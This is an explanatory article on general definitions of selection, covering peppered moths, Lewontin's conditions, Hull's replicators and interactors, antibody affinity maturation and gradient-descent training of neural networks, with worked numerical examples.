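# General accounts of selection: genes, antibodies, operant behavior and neural network training

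## What is selection, and why look for one definition of it?

Selection is a process in which some members of a varied group leave more successors than others because of how they differ, so the group's make-up changes over time. The most familiar case is natural selection, Charles Darwin's explanation of how living things come to suit their surroundings. Immunologists also use the term when the body multiplies the cells whose antibodies best fit an invading microbe, and some psychologists use it when behavior that brings food or praise becomes more frequent. In *A general account of selection* (2001), the philosopher David Hull, the immunologist Rodney Langman and the behavior analyst Sigrid Glenn proposed one definition for all of these cases. Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher of biology, criticized the definition at the time and later ranked populations by how closely they approach the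 clear cases of Darwinian evolution. Engineers train artificial neural networks by making very many small corrections, and the resulting networks can suit their tasks remarkably well. Whether this training also counts as selection depends on how selection is defined.

### The peppered moth

The peppered moth, *Biston betularia*, rests on trees by day. It has a pale, speckled form and a black one. A single gene determines which form a moth takes, and one copy of the dark version makes it dark. Dark moths became common in Britain in the nineteenth century, when soot blackened the trees, and have quickly become rare again since about 1970, as the bark has grown cleaner. The standard explanation is that birds eat the moths that stand out, which are the pale ones on sooty bark and the dark ones on clean bark.

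By the 1990s some biologists doubted the experiments behind this explanation, in which researchers had often pinned dead moths to tree trunks or released live ones at unnaturally high densities. The geneticist Michael Majerus responded with a much larger experiment in a garden near Cambridge. He died before publishing it, and *Selective bird predation on the peppered moth* (Cook, Grant and colleagues, 2012) analyzed the results. Over six years Majerus released 4,864 moths, each into a netting sleeve around a branch, and removed the sleeves before dawn. He presumed that any moth missing from its resting place four hours after sunrise had been eaten. By that count predators took 100 of 342 dark moths (29 percent) and 963 of 4,522 pale ones (21 percent). Majerus saw birds take about a quarter of the missing moths. After allowing for differences between years, Cook and colleagues estimated that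 a dark moth was 91 percent as likely as a pale one to survive the day.

A difference this small can change a population quickly. If 120 moths in every 1,000 are dark, and they survive a day 91 percent as often as the pale ones, the dark share of the survivors is about 11 percent by evening. The survivors breed, their offspring inherit their color, and the birds then feed on a population with a slightly smaller share of dark moths. In light traps at Madingley, near the garden, the dark share of the catch fell from 12 percent in 2001 to 1 percent in 2007, although no individual moth changed color.

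### Lewontin's conditions

*The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) reduces Darwin's argument to three principles. Individuals differ in form, physiology or behavior (variation). Different forms survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments (differences in fitness). Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity). Lewontin wrote that a population will evolve as long as these principles hold.

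Lewontin's list includes neither genes nor a struggle over scarce food. Offspring must resemble their parents, but the resemblance can come from genes, other material in the cell or culture. To show that scarcity isn't needed, Lewontin gives the example of two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use. Suppose they start in equal numbers, and one doubles every 20 minutes and the other every 30. After an hour, the faster strain has multiplied eightfold and the slower fourfold, so the faster strain's share has risen from a half to two thirds, even though neither has taken food from the other.

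The list does not require organisms either. Lewontin concluded that "any entities in nature that have variation, reproduction, and heritability may evolve", and described experiments in which the biologist Sol Spiegelman and colleagues put RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, in a test tube with its building blocks and an enzyme that copies it. Copying errors produced mutant molecules, some of which took over. One mutant resisted a chemical that slows copying. With the chemical present, the mutant doubled in 2.0 minutes and the original in 4.1; without it, both doubled in 1.0 minute. The mutant was fitter only when the chemical was present, just as a dark wing is a handicap only on pale bark.

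The conditions do not quite guarantee change. In a later version, from 1985, Lewontin required that offspring resemble their parents in their traits, and called the conditions necessary and sufficient. Godfrey-Smith gives a counterexample in the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, and the following example fills in the details. Two large and two small individuals reproduce asexually. The large ones have three offspring between them, two large and one small, while the small ones have only one between them, which is small. Size varies, offspring tend to resemble their parents, and large individuals reproduce more. Yet the next generation again has two large and two small members, because imperfect inheritance has cancelled the advantage of size. Godfrey-Smith sees a trade-off, because a rule that predicts change exactly must assume a specific pattern of inheritance and therefore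 covers fewer cases.

### Replicators, interactors and drift

If molecules, cells and organisms can all evolve by selection, it is not obvious which of them selection acts on in a given case. The zoologist Richard Dawkins distinguished replicators from vehicles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005), he defined a replicator as anything that is copied, such as a gene, and a vehicle as a fairly discrete thing, such as a deer, that houses replicators and helps to preserve and spread them. Dawkins held that the debate over units of selection should be about replicators.

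Hull revised the distinction in 1980. He defined a replicator as an entity that passes on its structure directly when it replicates. He replaced the vehicle with the interactor, an entity that interacts as a whole with its environment in a way that causes some replicators to be copied more than others. In the moths, the color gene is the replicator and the moth is the interactor. When a robin sees and eats a moth, the gene becomes rarer. Hull's selection is a process in which the success and failure of interactors cause the replicators that helped produce them to spread unequally. The entity that evolves is the lineage, a sequence of ancestors and descendants, rather than the replicator or the interactor.

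The change from "vehicle" to "interactor" matters because "vehicle" suggests a body with genes riding inside it, whereas an interactor can be anything whose interaction with its surroundings causes some replicators to be copied more than others, from a group of animals down to a single gene. Lewontin had already described chromosomes in some fruit flies that get into more than half of a male's sperm. Such a chromosome is a replicator, and while sperm are forming it is also the interactor, since its own behavior gives it the advantage. Selection among whole flies works against the chromosome, because females with two copies of it reproduce less.

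The word "cause" in Hull's definition is also important, because one variant can survive better than another by accident. A gale might kill more dark moths than pale ones for reasons unrelated to color. Biologists call a change in the frequency of variants drift when it does not come from differences in how they interact with the environment. Drift matters most when numbers are small, and Majerus's data probably include a similar accident. In 2006 predators took 6 of 34 dark moths and 145 of 774 pale ones, so the dark moths did slightly better, which happened in no other year. If predators had eaten one more dark moth, the pale moths would have done better. Cook and colleagues calculated that a difference as large as the one across all years combined would arise only about three times in a thousand if predators took both forms at the same rate.

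Lewontin's conditions do not distinguish selection from accident. They require only that some variants leave more offspring than others, which can happen by accident, for example because of a gale. Many philosophers and biologists therefore treat fitness as a tendency to leave offspring. An animal with an even chance of having ten offspring or none has a fitness of five, however many it actually has. Godfrey-Smith is wary of drawing a sharp line between selection and accident, since what people call accidents also have ordinary physical causes, and there may just be more pattern in which variants do well in some cases than in others.

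### Sorting a group or altering its members

A group can also change without selection or drift. Levins and Lewontin (1983), in *Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution*, give the example of stars. Each star goes through much the same stages, swelling into a red giant, shrinking to a white dwarf and burning out, and the group changes because every star in it does. This is transformational change. Darwin's theory, by contrast, concerns variational change, in which the members differ from one another and the group changes because the proportions of the different kinds change.

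In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), the philosopher Elliott Sober illustrates the contrast with a classroom in which every child reads well. The school may have tested the children and admitted only the good readers, or it may have admitted everyone and taught them all to read well. The outcome is the same, but the explanations are of different kinds. Teaching explains the outcome by explaining why each child reads well. The admission test explains why the room contains only good readers, but not how any of them learned to read.

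For the same reason, some biologists have thought selection a rather poor explanation. Hugo de Vries, a pioneer of genetics, called it "only a sieve", which removes the unfit after some other process has produced the fit. Godfrey-Smith disagrees, with good reason. The school tests the children once and they do not reproduce, whereas in evolution the survivors of one round are the parents of the next. Suppose a useful organ needs two mutations, each of which occurs in one birth in a million. While only one animal carries the first mutation, the second is very unlikely to arise in its offspring. Once selection has spread the first to a million animals, the second can be expected to arise in one of their offspring within about a generation. Sorting makes new traits likely when it alternates with inheritance and fresh variation, which a one-time sieve lacks.

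### Selection outside evolution

Selection attracted psychologists because it can build well-fitted things without foresight. In a 1960 paper on "blind variation and selective retention", Donald Campbell argued that creative thought and other ways of gaining knowledge need a source of variations, a consistent way of choosing among them, and a means of keeping the ones chosen. The variations are blind in that nothing guarantees in advance which will work. For example, a person trying to solve a puzzle tests one idea after another, most of them useless, and keeps what helps.

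The behaviorist B. F. Skinner made a similar claim about action in *Selection by Consequences* (1981). A hungry rat moves about its cage, presses a lever by chance and gets food, and afterwards it presses the lever more often. Skinner called behavior operant when its past consequences affect how often it happens again. He explained the rat's apparent purpose by the food that earlier presses had produced, much as Darwin had explained the apparent design of an eye by the success of earlier eyes. Skinner also argued that cultural practices persist when they help the group.

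It would be a real gain if this were more than an analogy. Simon and Hessen, in *Selection as a Domain-general Evolutionary Process*, cite a complaint by Glenn and a colleague that explaining a change in behavior by "learning" is like explaining the living world by "evolution" before Darwin, because it names the change without identifying the process behind it. Selection is at least a process with parts that one can look for. The answer also matters to philosophers of mind. On some theories, a mental state is about something because it has a function, and it has that function because selection produced it. *Learning and Selection* (2008) applies a slightly modified version of the 2001 definition to learning and finds that some kinds of learning are selection but many are not, which is a problem for theories that need selection to give mental states their functions.

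A general definition of selection risks covering anything. According to Hull's *A Mechanism and Its Metaphysics*, a general analysis should include biological evolution, the immune response and cultural learning, but exclude lead balls rolling down slopes and planets circling the sun. If selection means only that a system could have ended up in many states and its surroundings determined which, then a ball at the bottom of a slope has undergone selection, and the word explains nothing. If selection requires DNA, the definition may still include the immune system, but it rules out the rat's lever pressing by stipulation. Lewontin's conditions avoid both mistakes, since balls have no offspring and the conditions don't mention DNA, but they leave the harder problem that one lever press does not give birth to another. *Behavior and the General Evolutionary Process* accepts that selection can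 explain behavior only if an animal's behavior forms a population whose composition changes. Without such a population, the change in the rat is more like a child's improvement through lessons than like selection.

### How a neural network is trained

People also usually picture a neural network's learning as rolling downhill. A network is a computer program that uses a lot of simple arithmetic to turn an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of what is in it. The adjustable numbers in that arithmetic are its weights, and a large network has billions of them. Training usually begins with random weights and bad outputs. The loss is a single number that measures how far the outputs are from the right answers. Calculus gives the slope of the loss for each weight, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. Together, these slopes form the gradient,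 which points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent therefore moves the weights the opposite way, by the rule *new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient*, where the learning rate is a small number that sets the step length. Suppose a network has one weight and its output is the weight times the input. If the weight is 1, the input is 2 and the right answer is 6, the output is 2 and the loss, here the square of the error, is 16. The slope is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2, or −16. With a learning rate of 0.05, the new weight is 1 − 0.05 × (−16) = 1.8, so the output rises to 3.6 and the loss falls to 5.76. A second update, using the slope at the new weight, brings the weight to 2.28 and the loss to about 2.07. Further updates bring the weight closer to 3, where the output is exactly 6.

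## How do Hull, Langman and Glenn define selection?

In 2001, Hull, Langman and Glenn defined selection as repeated cycles of replication, variation and environmental interaction in which the interaction causes replication to be differential, meaning that some variants leave more copies than others. Over many cycles, the resulting lineages evolve. A network in training improves by repeated small steps, but repetition and improvement alone don't meet this definition.

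The definition mentions neither genes nor organisms. Most people who had described culture or science as evolving had started with genes and looked for counterparts to them. In *A Mechanism and Its Metaphysics* (1988), Hull recommended starting instead with a general analysis that favors no one kind of selection. He pointed out that the immune response differs from gene-based evolution as radically as changes in scientific ideas do, so the details of gene-based evolution may be a poor guide to other kinds of selection.

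### The cycle in a herd of deer

Darden and Cain (1989), in *Selection Type Theories*, give the example of deer that escape predators by running fast. All three processes occur in such a herd. When a deer makes eggs or sperm, its cells copy its genes (replication). Some of the copies contain errors, and mating brings genes together in new combinations, so fawns differ in many ways, including how fast they will be able to run (variation). Wolves catch slow deer more often than fast ones (environmental interaction). The survivors breed, so genes that help to make a deer fast leave more copies than other versions do, and are more common in the herd when the next round of copying begins.

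Besides requiring all three processes, Hull and colleagues require replication to alternate with environmental interaction, so that the interaction affects how widely the changes that arise in copying spread. This condition would fail if the wolves caught only deer that were too old to breed. Slow deer would still die sooner, but they would already have left as many fawns as the fast ones, so genes for speed would not spread. The condition would also fail if a deer's speed depended only on how well it had fed as a fawn. The wolves would then catch the slow deer before they bred, but no gene would become more common as a result, because fast and slow deer would on average carry the same genes.

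In the herd, the genes are the replicators and the deer are the interactors. Organisms do most of the interacting in biological evolution, but the definition does not require interactors to be organisms. If it did, it would exclude the immune response, in which the organism only contains the interactors.

### Variation without an adjective

Campbell had described the variations in a selection process as blind, and others have called them random or undirected. Hull and colleagues use no adjective. Each of these adjectives causes problems even in biology. Mutations have physical causes and are more frequent at some places in the DNA than at others, so they are neither uncaused nor equally likely. Biologists who call them random usually mean that a mutation does not become more likely because it would be useful. That is broadly true of genes, but selection doesn't depend on it. A plant breeder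 may guide variation by crossing two varieties because she expects hardy offspring, and selection can still occur if frost kills some of the seedlings and not others because of how they differ.

Darden and Cain similarly argue that a theory of selection can leave out how the variants arose, as long as they exist before the environment acts on them. They think it can also leave open how large the differences between variants are, a question on which Darwin and de Vries disagreed. Darwin emphasized small individual differences, while de Vries emphasized large mutations.

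Requiring that variants come first still helps distinguish selection from what Darden and Cain call instruction. In an instructive process, the environment shapes the adapted form directly, so a range of unsuitable forms doesn't have to arise first. The inheritance of acquired characteristics would work this way. If being chased by wolves made deer faster, and their fawns inherited the extra speed, the herd would get faster even if the wolves never caught anything and all the deer bred equally. Darden and Cain note that nobody has found a successful mechanism for this kind of inheritance.

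Instruction would avoid the waste of unsuitable variants. Hull and colleagues call selection incredibly wasteful and inefficient, and consider this the main reason it can generate complexity and novelty. Instruction and selection can also combine. If breeders could guide variation so well that every fawn was born with exactly the speed it needed, the wolves would have no differences in speed to act on. Leaving out the adjective makes guided variation compatible with selection, but selection explains less of the final fit as the guidance improves.

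Some apparent adaptation is neither selection nor instruction. When researchers add the sugar lactose to a culture of certain bacteria, the bacteria start making the enzymes that digest it. The bacteria already have the genes for these enzymes, and the lactose causes them to be switched on. Biologists once called this enzyme adaptation, as if the bacteria were acquiring a new ability. Darden and Cain classify it as a preprogrammed response, which is less creative than selection or instruction because it produces no new type of adapted form.

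### Copying and information

Hull and colleagues hold that replication involves both iteration, or repetition, and information. A dripping tap produces one drop after another, and the drops vary in size, but this is not replication because the state of the tap determines the size of each drop, and a large drop does not make the next one large. When a cell copies a gene, the order of the chemical units in the old gene determines the order in the new one. If the old gene had been different, the copy would have differed in the same way. "Information" means whatever passes from the original to the copy.

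Hull, Langman and Glenn admit that they have no adequate account of what information is. The best-known measure comes from Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication, in which information is a reduction in uncertainty. Suppose that equal numbers of peppered moths live in two woods, and that 90 percent are dark in the sooty wood and 10 percent in the clean one. Someone guessing the color of a moth picked at random from the two woods faces 1 bit of uncertainty, the same as for the toss of a fair coin. Learning which wood the moth came from reduces the uncertainty to about 0.47 bits, so the state of the trees carries about 0.53 bits of information about the moth's color. The moth's color gene carries the full bit. By this measure soot and genes differ only in degree, although moths pass on their genes but not the soot.

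A narrower idea of information, such as a code like the one in genes, would exclude the soot. In the genetic code, most groups of three chemical letters specify one of the building blocks of a protein. But hardly anything outside the cell has such a code, so a definition that required one would apply to little besides genes. Shannon's measure is too broad and the genetic code too narrow, so the definition depends on a meaning of information in between, which nobody has specified. This makes little difference for deer, since everyone agrees that genes replicate, but it matters in disputed cases, which a general definition is supposed to help with.

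### One cycle or many

Hull, Langman and Glenn deliberately included the word "repeated" in their definition, departing from Darden and Cain, whose account describes a single cycle. Darden and Cain wanted an outline that would fit natural selection, the production of antibodies and certain theories of the brain. Their outline begins with a set of individuals, some of which have a property P, in an environment with a critical factor F. Because of F, individuals with P interact with the environment differently from those without it, and as a result those with P benefit and the others suffer. In the case of peppered moths, P is dark color and F is the soot on the trees. The dark moths benefit because birds overlook more of them.

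Under this definition, selection is complete once some individuals have benefited and others have suffered. Individuals with P, or something associated with them, may then reproduce more. Benefits may later build up over many generations and produce a lineage.

Darden and Cain separate the benefit from reproduction for several reasons. If selection is simply unequal survival and reproduction, then "survival of the fittest" means the survival of those that survive, which explains nothing. A separate benefit, such as escaping a bird or finding food, explains why some reproduce more. Benefit also doesn't always depend on reproducing well. A grape breeder may choose vines that produce few seeds, and growers then plant more of those vines for that reason. In Gerald Edelman's 1978 theory of the brain, nothing reproduces. Edelman supposed that small groups of brain cells differ in their internal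 wiring, so some respond to a given signal better than others, and that responding strengthens a group so that it responds more readily the next time. To cover this case, Darden and Cain suggest widening the last stage to "reproduction or amplification or reinforcement". They also suggest calling theories without a reproduction step theories of "election", a word that the geneticist Joshua Lederberg had used in 1959.

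Hull, Langman and Glenn treat iteration as central to all the kinds of selection they examine. A single round of selection, like de Vries's sieve, can only pick from existing variants. In 1980 Hull had defined a lineage as something that changes indefinitely through replication and interaction. A lineage therefore needs many rounds, with new variants arising between them.

The two accounts also serve different purposes. Darden and Cain imagine a scientist who has noticed that one thing has come to fit another and wants to build a theory of how it happened. A loose outline suits this scientist because its blanks show what the theory still needs. When Darden and Cain filled in the outline for Edelman's theory, they found that the theory did not specify which features of a group's wiring make it fit a particular signal. This gap would have been just as visible in an outline of election. A single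 cycle is therefore enough for finding gaps in theories, but not for explaining how something as elaborate as an eye came about, which is the kind of achievement that first made selection interesting.

### Interaction as a cause

The definition also requires that interaction with the environment *cause* the difference in replication. This excludes drift, which Lewontin's three conditions allow. Darden and Cain argue that his list needs a fourth component, interaction, to explain why reproduction is unequal. They draw on the paleontologists Elisabeth Vrba and Stephen Jay Gould, who in 1986 distinguished sorting from selection. Sorting is any difference in birth and death among varying individuals, whatever its cause. Selection and drift are both possible causes of sorting.

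Even a difference in interaction is not enough for selection if it has no consequences. Darden and Cain give the example of toads whose tongues differ in length. Toads with long tongues can catch insects that are farther away, but when insects are plentiful, every toad gets enough to eat and the long-tongued ones gain no advantage. If insects became scarce, the same difference could start to matter, even though the toads had not changed. This is why Darden and Cain complain that earlier accounts neglected the environment.

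The individuals must also face some common influence. Sober, whom Darden and Cain quote, imagines two populations on opposite sides of the universe, one of which happens to outbreed the other. Their proportions in the combined total change, but it makes no sense to call this one process of selection, because nothing acts on both populations. Hull made the related point in 1980 that selection can act only on things with a particular location in space and time.

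Requiring a cause makes selection harder to detect. A biologist can count dark moths to show that they have become rarer, but has to learn what killed them, and whether their color contributed, before calling the change selection. The requirement is still reasonable, because without it every fluctuation in a small population would count as selection, and selection would no longer explain why living things suit their surroundings.

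### Heredity without replicators

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the 2001 article with commentaries by other researchers and a response from Hull, Langman and Glenn. In it, they noted that most commentators accepted variation and environmental interaction, and that the criticism centered on replication, particularly their use of information to explain it.

Godfrey-Smith's commentary makes this criticism most directly. He agreed that some selection processes involve replicators and information but argued that others involve neither, so a general description meant to help researchers find selection in new fields should leave both out. Selection requires heredity, a reliable resemblance between parents and offspring, whether or not anything is copied.

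Inherited gut microbes are one of his examples, and koalas show how such a case could work. A young koala eats a soft form of its mother's droppings, which contains microbes that help it digest eucalyptus leaves. If some mothers had a better mix of microbes than others, their young would digest leaves better, survive more often and pass on a similar mix. Good digestion would then spread by selection even if all koalas had identical genes. The microbes do copy their own genes whenever they divide, as a defender of replicators can point out, but a young koala receives a community of many species in rough proportions, and no single thing is copied that makes it a good digester. Its digestion resembles its mother's because many separate lineages of microbes have moved from her gut to its own.

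Godfrey-Smith's other example is prions, which are proteins folded into an abnormal shape. When a prion meets a normal protein of the same kind, it can make that protein fold the same way, and the new prion can then convert others. Prions cause mad cow disease, and yeast cells pass some prions on to their daughter cells. A prion seems to be a replicator because it passes on its structure directly, but it passes on only its shape. The converted protein's amino acid sequence stays the same, and no code is involved.

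Prions therefore create a dilemma for the information requirement. If information means something like a code, prions lack it, and the definition excludes a process in which variants multiply at different rates and pass on their differences. If information means only that the structure of one thing determines the structure of the next, prions have it, but the word then adds little to the idea that like produces like. Hull, Langman and Glenn kept replication as one of their three processes, but they admitted that they lacked the account of information needed to resolve the dilemma, so the objection stands. Godfrey-Smith's later work, which ranks populations by degrees, starts from heredity rather than replication.

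William Baum, a behavior analyst, would have gone further and replaced replication with recurrence, which requires only that things of the same kind keep appearing, so that their frequency can rise or fall. This suits the study of behavior, where one action does not literally copy another. However, recurrence alone would also include processes that are not selection. Thunderstorms recur, they vary in strength, and a warmer sea can make strong ones more frequent, but earlier strong storms do not make later ones stronger. A recurrence account therefore needs some further link between earlier and later instances, which brings it close to heredity.

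### Planetary rings and grades of selection

The behavior analyst Charles Catania raised the opposite worry, that the definition excludes some cases without a good reason. His example was the rings of planets. Saturn's rings consist of pieces of ice and rock, and there are gaps between the rings. At the inner edge of the widest gap, a particle circles Saturn twice for each orbit of the moon Mimas. Mimas therefore repeatedly pulls on the particle at the same points of its orbit, which disturbs the orbit. Particles on other orbits escape this disturbance and stay where they are. The particles vary, they interact with their environment, and their orbits affect which of them last.

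Under Darden and Cain's outline, the rings come close to being a case of selection. The particles are the set, property P is a stable orbit, and the critical factor F is the moon's pull. Particles with P "benefit" by staying in place. Nothing reproduces, but the outline makes reproduction optional. At most, the rings would be a case of election. The 2001 definition excludes them because a particle that stays in orbit does not make further particles with the same orbit. Hull had already required in 1988 that a general analysis of selection exclude a similar case, planets circling the sun.

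If the definition is meant to pick out processes that can build new and complex things, the lack of inheritance in Saturn's rings is a principled reason to treat them differently from deer, not just a choice of wording. The pull of Mimas can leave a sharp, regular gap in the rings, but only by removing particles. However long it continues, the surviving particles do not serve as the starting point for better-placed ones.

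Ring particles do sometimes collide and break, and the pieces start out on nearly the same orbit as the original particle. If any reliable resemblance between parent and offspring is enough for heredity, and breaking counts as reproduction, then the rings have heredity too. Critics who drop replication and information from the definition must either find another way to exclude broken rocks or accept them as very poor examples of selection. Hull, Langman and Glenn therefore have a reason to require something stronger than resemblance, even though they could not say exactly what.

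To get around the dispute, the philosopher Bence Nanay proposed three grades of selection instead of one definition: one-step, iterated one-step and multi-step. The school that admits only good readers uses one-step selection, since it sorts a varied group once. If it also tested its pupils every year and expelled the weakest, the selection would be iterated, with the survivors of one test going on to the next. Only multi-step selection includes replication, in which the survivors leave copies and the next round acts on those copies.

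Replication with occasional changes can renew the variety that repeated sorting uses up. Suppose that a thousand things go through rounds of sorting that each remove half of them. After ten rounds about one is left, and unless something else has changed it, it is no better than the best of the original thousand. If the survivors of each round instead double their number, with occasional changes in the copies, there are still a thousand after ten rounds, and some of them may be better than anything in the original group.

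Under Nanay's scheme, Catania's rings are a lower grade of selection, and the definition of Hull and colleagues describes roughly the highest. Much of the disagreement is then about which grades should be called selection. A drawback is that a sieve shaking gravel also counts, so calling a process "selection" says very little about it. But the scheme allows Edelman's brain theory to have something in common with evolution without being the same kind of thing. It does not help with the problem of information, because one still has to know what counts as a copy to tell whether a process belongs in the highest grade.

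## Does the antibody response fit the definition?

Hull, Langman and Glenn conceded that only one part of the antibody response, affinity maturation, strictly meets the 2001 definition. During affinity maturation, B cells, the white blood cells that make antibodies, go through repeated rounds of mutation and selection. The earlier stages create variety and sort it, but without the repeated cycle that the definition requires.

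### How a B cell gets its antibody

An antibody is a Y-shaped protein that binds to a particular target, its antigen, such as a protein on the surface of a virus. It has two identical heavy chains and two identical light chains. It binds the antigen at the tips of the Y, where a heavy chain and a light chain meet. These tips, called the variable regions, differ greatly from one antibody to another.

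Animals inherit sets of short gene segments rather than a finished gene for each antibody, and each B cell joins a few of these segments as it develops. Li and Dai (2023), in *Mesoscale sequence feature modulates AID activity in antibody diversification*, list three kinds of segment: variable (V), diversity (D) and joining (J). A heavy-chain gene needs one of each, and a light-chain gene needs only a V and a J. Chance largely determines which segments a cell joins, and enzymes add and remove a few letters of DNA at the joints. The cell then carries its antibody on its surface as a receptor, and its daughter cells inherit the joined genes.

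Hull and colleagues used a simpler picture, in which a V segment joins directly to the constant part of the chain. Their figures of about 100 heavy chains and 100 light chains give 10,000 pairs, which is much too low. Humans have roughly 40 working V segments, 23 D segments and 6 J segments for the heavy chain, which can combine in 40 × 23 × 6 = 5,520 ways. The light-chain segments can combine in about 300 ways, which makes more than 1.5 million pairs. The random letters at the joints raise the number much further.

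Some of these antibodies bind to the body's own molecules. Many of the B cells that carry them die early, switch to a different light chain or stop responding. This removal of self-reactive cells is a sieve, like the school that admits only good readers, because the cells that pass have not yet copied themselves.

When a microbe enters the body, its antigens fit the receptors of only a few B cells. Those cells multiply, usually with help from other white blood cells called T cells, and many of their descendants release antibodies into the blood. Each B cell and its descendants form a clone, so immunologists call this stage clonal selection. A kind of antibody that was very rare before the infection can become common within days.

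### Mutation and renewed selection

Some of the multiplying B cells gather in germinal centers, temporary structures in the lymph nodes and spleen. An enzyme there called AID damages the genes for the variable regions by turning the DNA letter C into U, which normally occurs only in RNA. When the cell copies or repairs the damaged spot, it often leaves a different letter there. This process is called somatic hypermutation. "Somatic" means that it happens in body cells, not in eggs or sperm.

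Hull and colleagues put the mutation rate at about one per thousand bases per cell generation, against one in a billion elsewhere. These figures have held up better than the count of chains. The review *Immunoglobulins or Antibodies* also gives about one in a thousand, roughly a million times the spontaneous rate in other cells. The two variable regions together are about 700 bases long, so at this rate a daughter cell gets 0.7 new mutations on average.

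A germinal center has a dark zone, where B cells divide and mutate, and a light zone, where they compete. In the light zone, each cell uses its altered receptors to capture antigen and then shows fragments of it to helper T cells. There are too few helper T cells for all the B cells. The B cells that capture the most antigen tend to get the most help, and they return to the dark zone to divide and mutate again. Most of the others die. Over several weeks, the B cells' average affinity (how strongly their receptors bind the antigen) rises.

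Each part of the definition has a counterpart in the antibody response. The joined antibody genes are the replicators, and the B cells are the interactors. The B cells' environment is mostly antigen and helper T cells, all inside one animal. Replication alternates with interaction, and a mutation that arises in one round can spread in the next.

The definition also requires interaction to cause the differences in replication. This is harder to establish, because a mutation can become common just by arising often, and AID causes mutations at some places in the genes far more often than at others. *Replaying germinal center evolution on a quantified affinity landscape* separates the two causes. The researchers measured how often each base mutates in "passenger" copies of the antibody genes, which pick up mutations but do not contribute to the receptor, so selection for binding cannot affect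 them. They also measured how 1,275 possible changes to the protein affect its binding. Both measurements helped to predict how common a change became in the germinal centers. Better binding therefore causes some mutations to spread, although how often a mutation arises also affects how common it becomes.

### Why one burst of variety is not enough

An immune system could in principle work without hypermutation, by making all its variants at the start and then multiplying those that happened to fit an antigen. Hull and colleagues call this "big-bang" diversification. They say it doesn't count as selection under their definition, because variation arises only once instead of in every cycle.

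The bone marrow makes new B cells throughout life, but this does not supply the missing cycle, because the new variation does not build on earlier success. Each new cell joins gene segments afresh from the set the animal inherited. After one antibody has helped clear an infection, the next B cells to develop are no more likely to make a similar one.

This limits how good a fit a big bang can produce. Suppose an excellent antibody differs from a fairly good one by ten particular letters of DNA. At hypermutation's usual rate, and if all changes are equally likely, a given letter changes to a particular other letter in about one daughter cell in 3,000. All ten changes would occur together in about one cell in 6 × 10³⁴, and a human body has fewer than 10¹⁴ cells of its own. If instead each change improves binding a little, and each improved cell multiplies before the next change arises, each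 step takes only a few thousand cells, and a germinal center holds about 2,000 at a time.

Some useful antibodies do need this many steps. A few people with HIV develop antibodies that work against many strains of the virus. According to *Clonal dynamics of germinal center refueling by secondary immunization*, such breadth seems to require dozens of mutations, many of them improbable, which accumulate over years. Zuo, Gautam and colleagues (2025) report in *Somatic hypermutation unlocks antibody specificities beyond the primary repertoire* that, besides strengthening existing binding, hypermutation can produce antibodies for targets that the starting set does not recognize.

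The 2001 definition excludes clonal selection, the stage that made the immune system a standard example of selection. Clonal selection meets Lewontin's conditions, since B cells vary, daughters carry the same receptors as their mothers, and cells that bind the antigen multiply more. Darden and Cain designed their single-cycle outline partly to include it. Hull and colleagues are consistent in excluding it, because multiplying a good antibody a thousandfold does not make it bind any better. But immunologists are not misusing the word "selection" when they speak of "clonal selection", so the 2001 definition describes a narrower process than the one they have in mind.

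The drawback would be greater if affinity maturation hardly mattered to the animal, but recent evidence is against the claim in the 2001 discussion that it is of marginal significance. The mouse study *B cell immunity to the Lassa virus glycoprotein* compared B cells that mutate normally with B cells whose defective AID cuts their mutation rate by up to about ten times. The researchers gave mice one kind or the other, vaccinated them and infected them four weeks later. Mice with normal B cells controlled the virus, but in mice with the defective ones, virus levels fell for a while and had risen again by day 14. The experiment probably exaggerates how much a healthy animal depends on hypermutation, because the researchers had removed the mice's killer T cells, which would otherwise have helped to fight the infection. Even so, it shows that hypermutation can determine whether antibodies keep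 a virus under control.

### Successful cells mutate less

In 2001 immunologists generally assumed that B cells mutate at a steady rate each time they divide. Harmful mutations greatly outnumber helpful ones, and the cells that bind best get the most help and divide the most. At a steady rate, their descendants would therefore accumulate the most harmful mutations. In 2025 two studies in *Nature* showed that mice largely avoid this buildup.

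*Transient silencing of hypermutation preserves B cell affinity during clonal bursting* (Pae, Schwan and colleagues, 2025) begins with clonal bursts, in which the descendants of a single B cell take over a whole germinal center within days. During a burst, cells divide many times in the dark zone without returning to the light zone for another test. At the standard mutation rate, about a third of daughters should get a new mutation in the heavy-chain variable region at each division. After ten divisions, only about 18 of 1,024 cells would still have the founder's sequence.

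The researchers sequenced B cells from 12 germinal centers that had undergone a burst. On average, 32 percent of the cells had the same heavy-chain sequence as the presumed founder. They then simulated each burst 10,000 times at the standard rate, and only 21 of the 120,000 simulations produced as large a share of unmutated cells as the real germinal center. The best-fitting rate was about 0.30 mutations per thousand bases, less than a third of the standard figure. At that rate, about 350 of the 1,024 cells would keep the founder's sequence.

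The team also forced B cells to divide more. They gave mice a mixture of B cells, a few of which had a surface protein that the others lacked, and later injected an antibody that delivered extra antigen to those few. Helper T cells then helped those cells unusually strongly. The B cells also contained a red fluorescent protein, and the amount in each cell halved with every division, so the team could tell from a cell's dimness how many times it had divided. Over three days, untreated cells divided 3.9 times on average, and the treated cells that the team sequenced divided about 7.5 times. Yet the treated cells had slightly fewer mutations, 1.1 per cell against 1.6. The mutation rate fell from 0.95 to 0.17 per thousand bases per division.

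The fall occurred because mutation stopped completely for the first 48 hours, while the cells were dividing fast, and then resumed at nearly the normal rate. Expression of the gene for AID had not dropped. Hypermutation seems to happen mainly in a short resting phase after a cell divides, and rapidly dividing cells skip that phase. A B cell that receives strong help can therefore make many accurate copies of itself, most of which mutate only after the last division, shortly before they return to the light zone.

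Pae and colleagues used a computer model to find out what would happen without the pause. They ran 1,000 simulated germinal centers in which cells mutated after every division and 1,000 in which they mutated only after the last division of each visit to the dark zone. With constant mutation, the germinal centers were smaller and their B cells bound the antigen less well. Cells produced in a burst averaged 7.7 mutations from the founder, compared with 0.57 with the pause.

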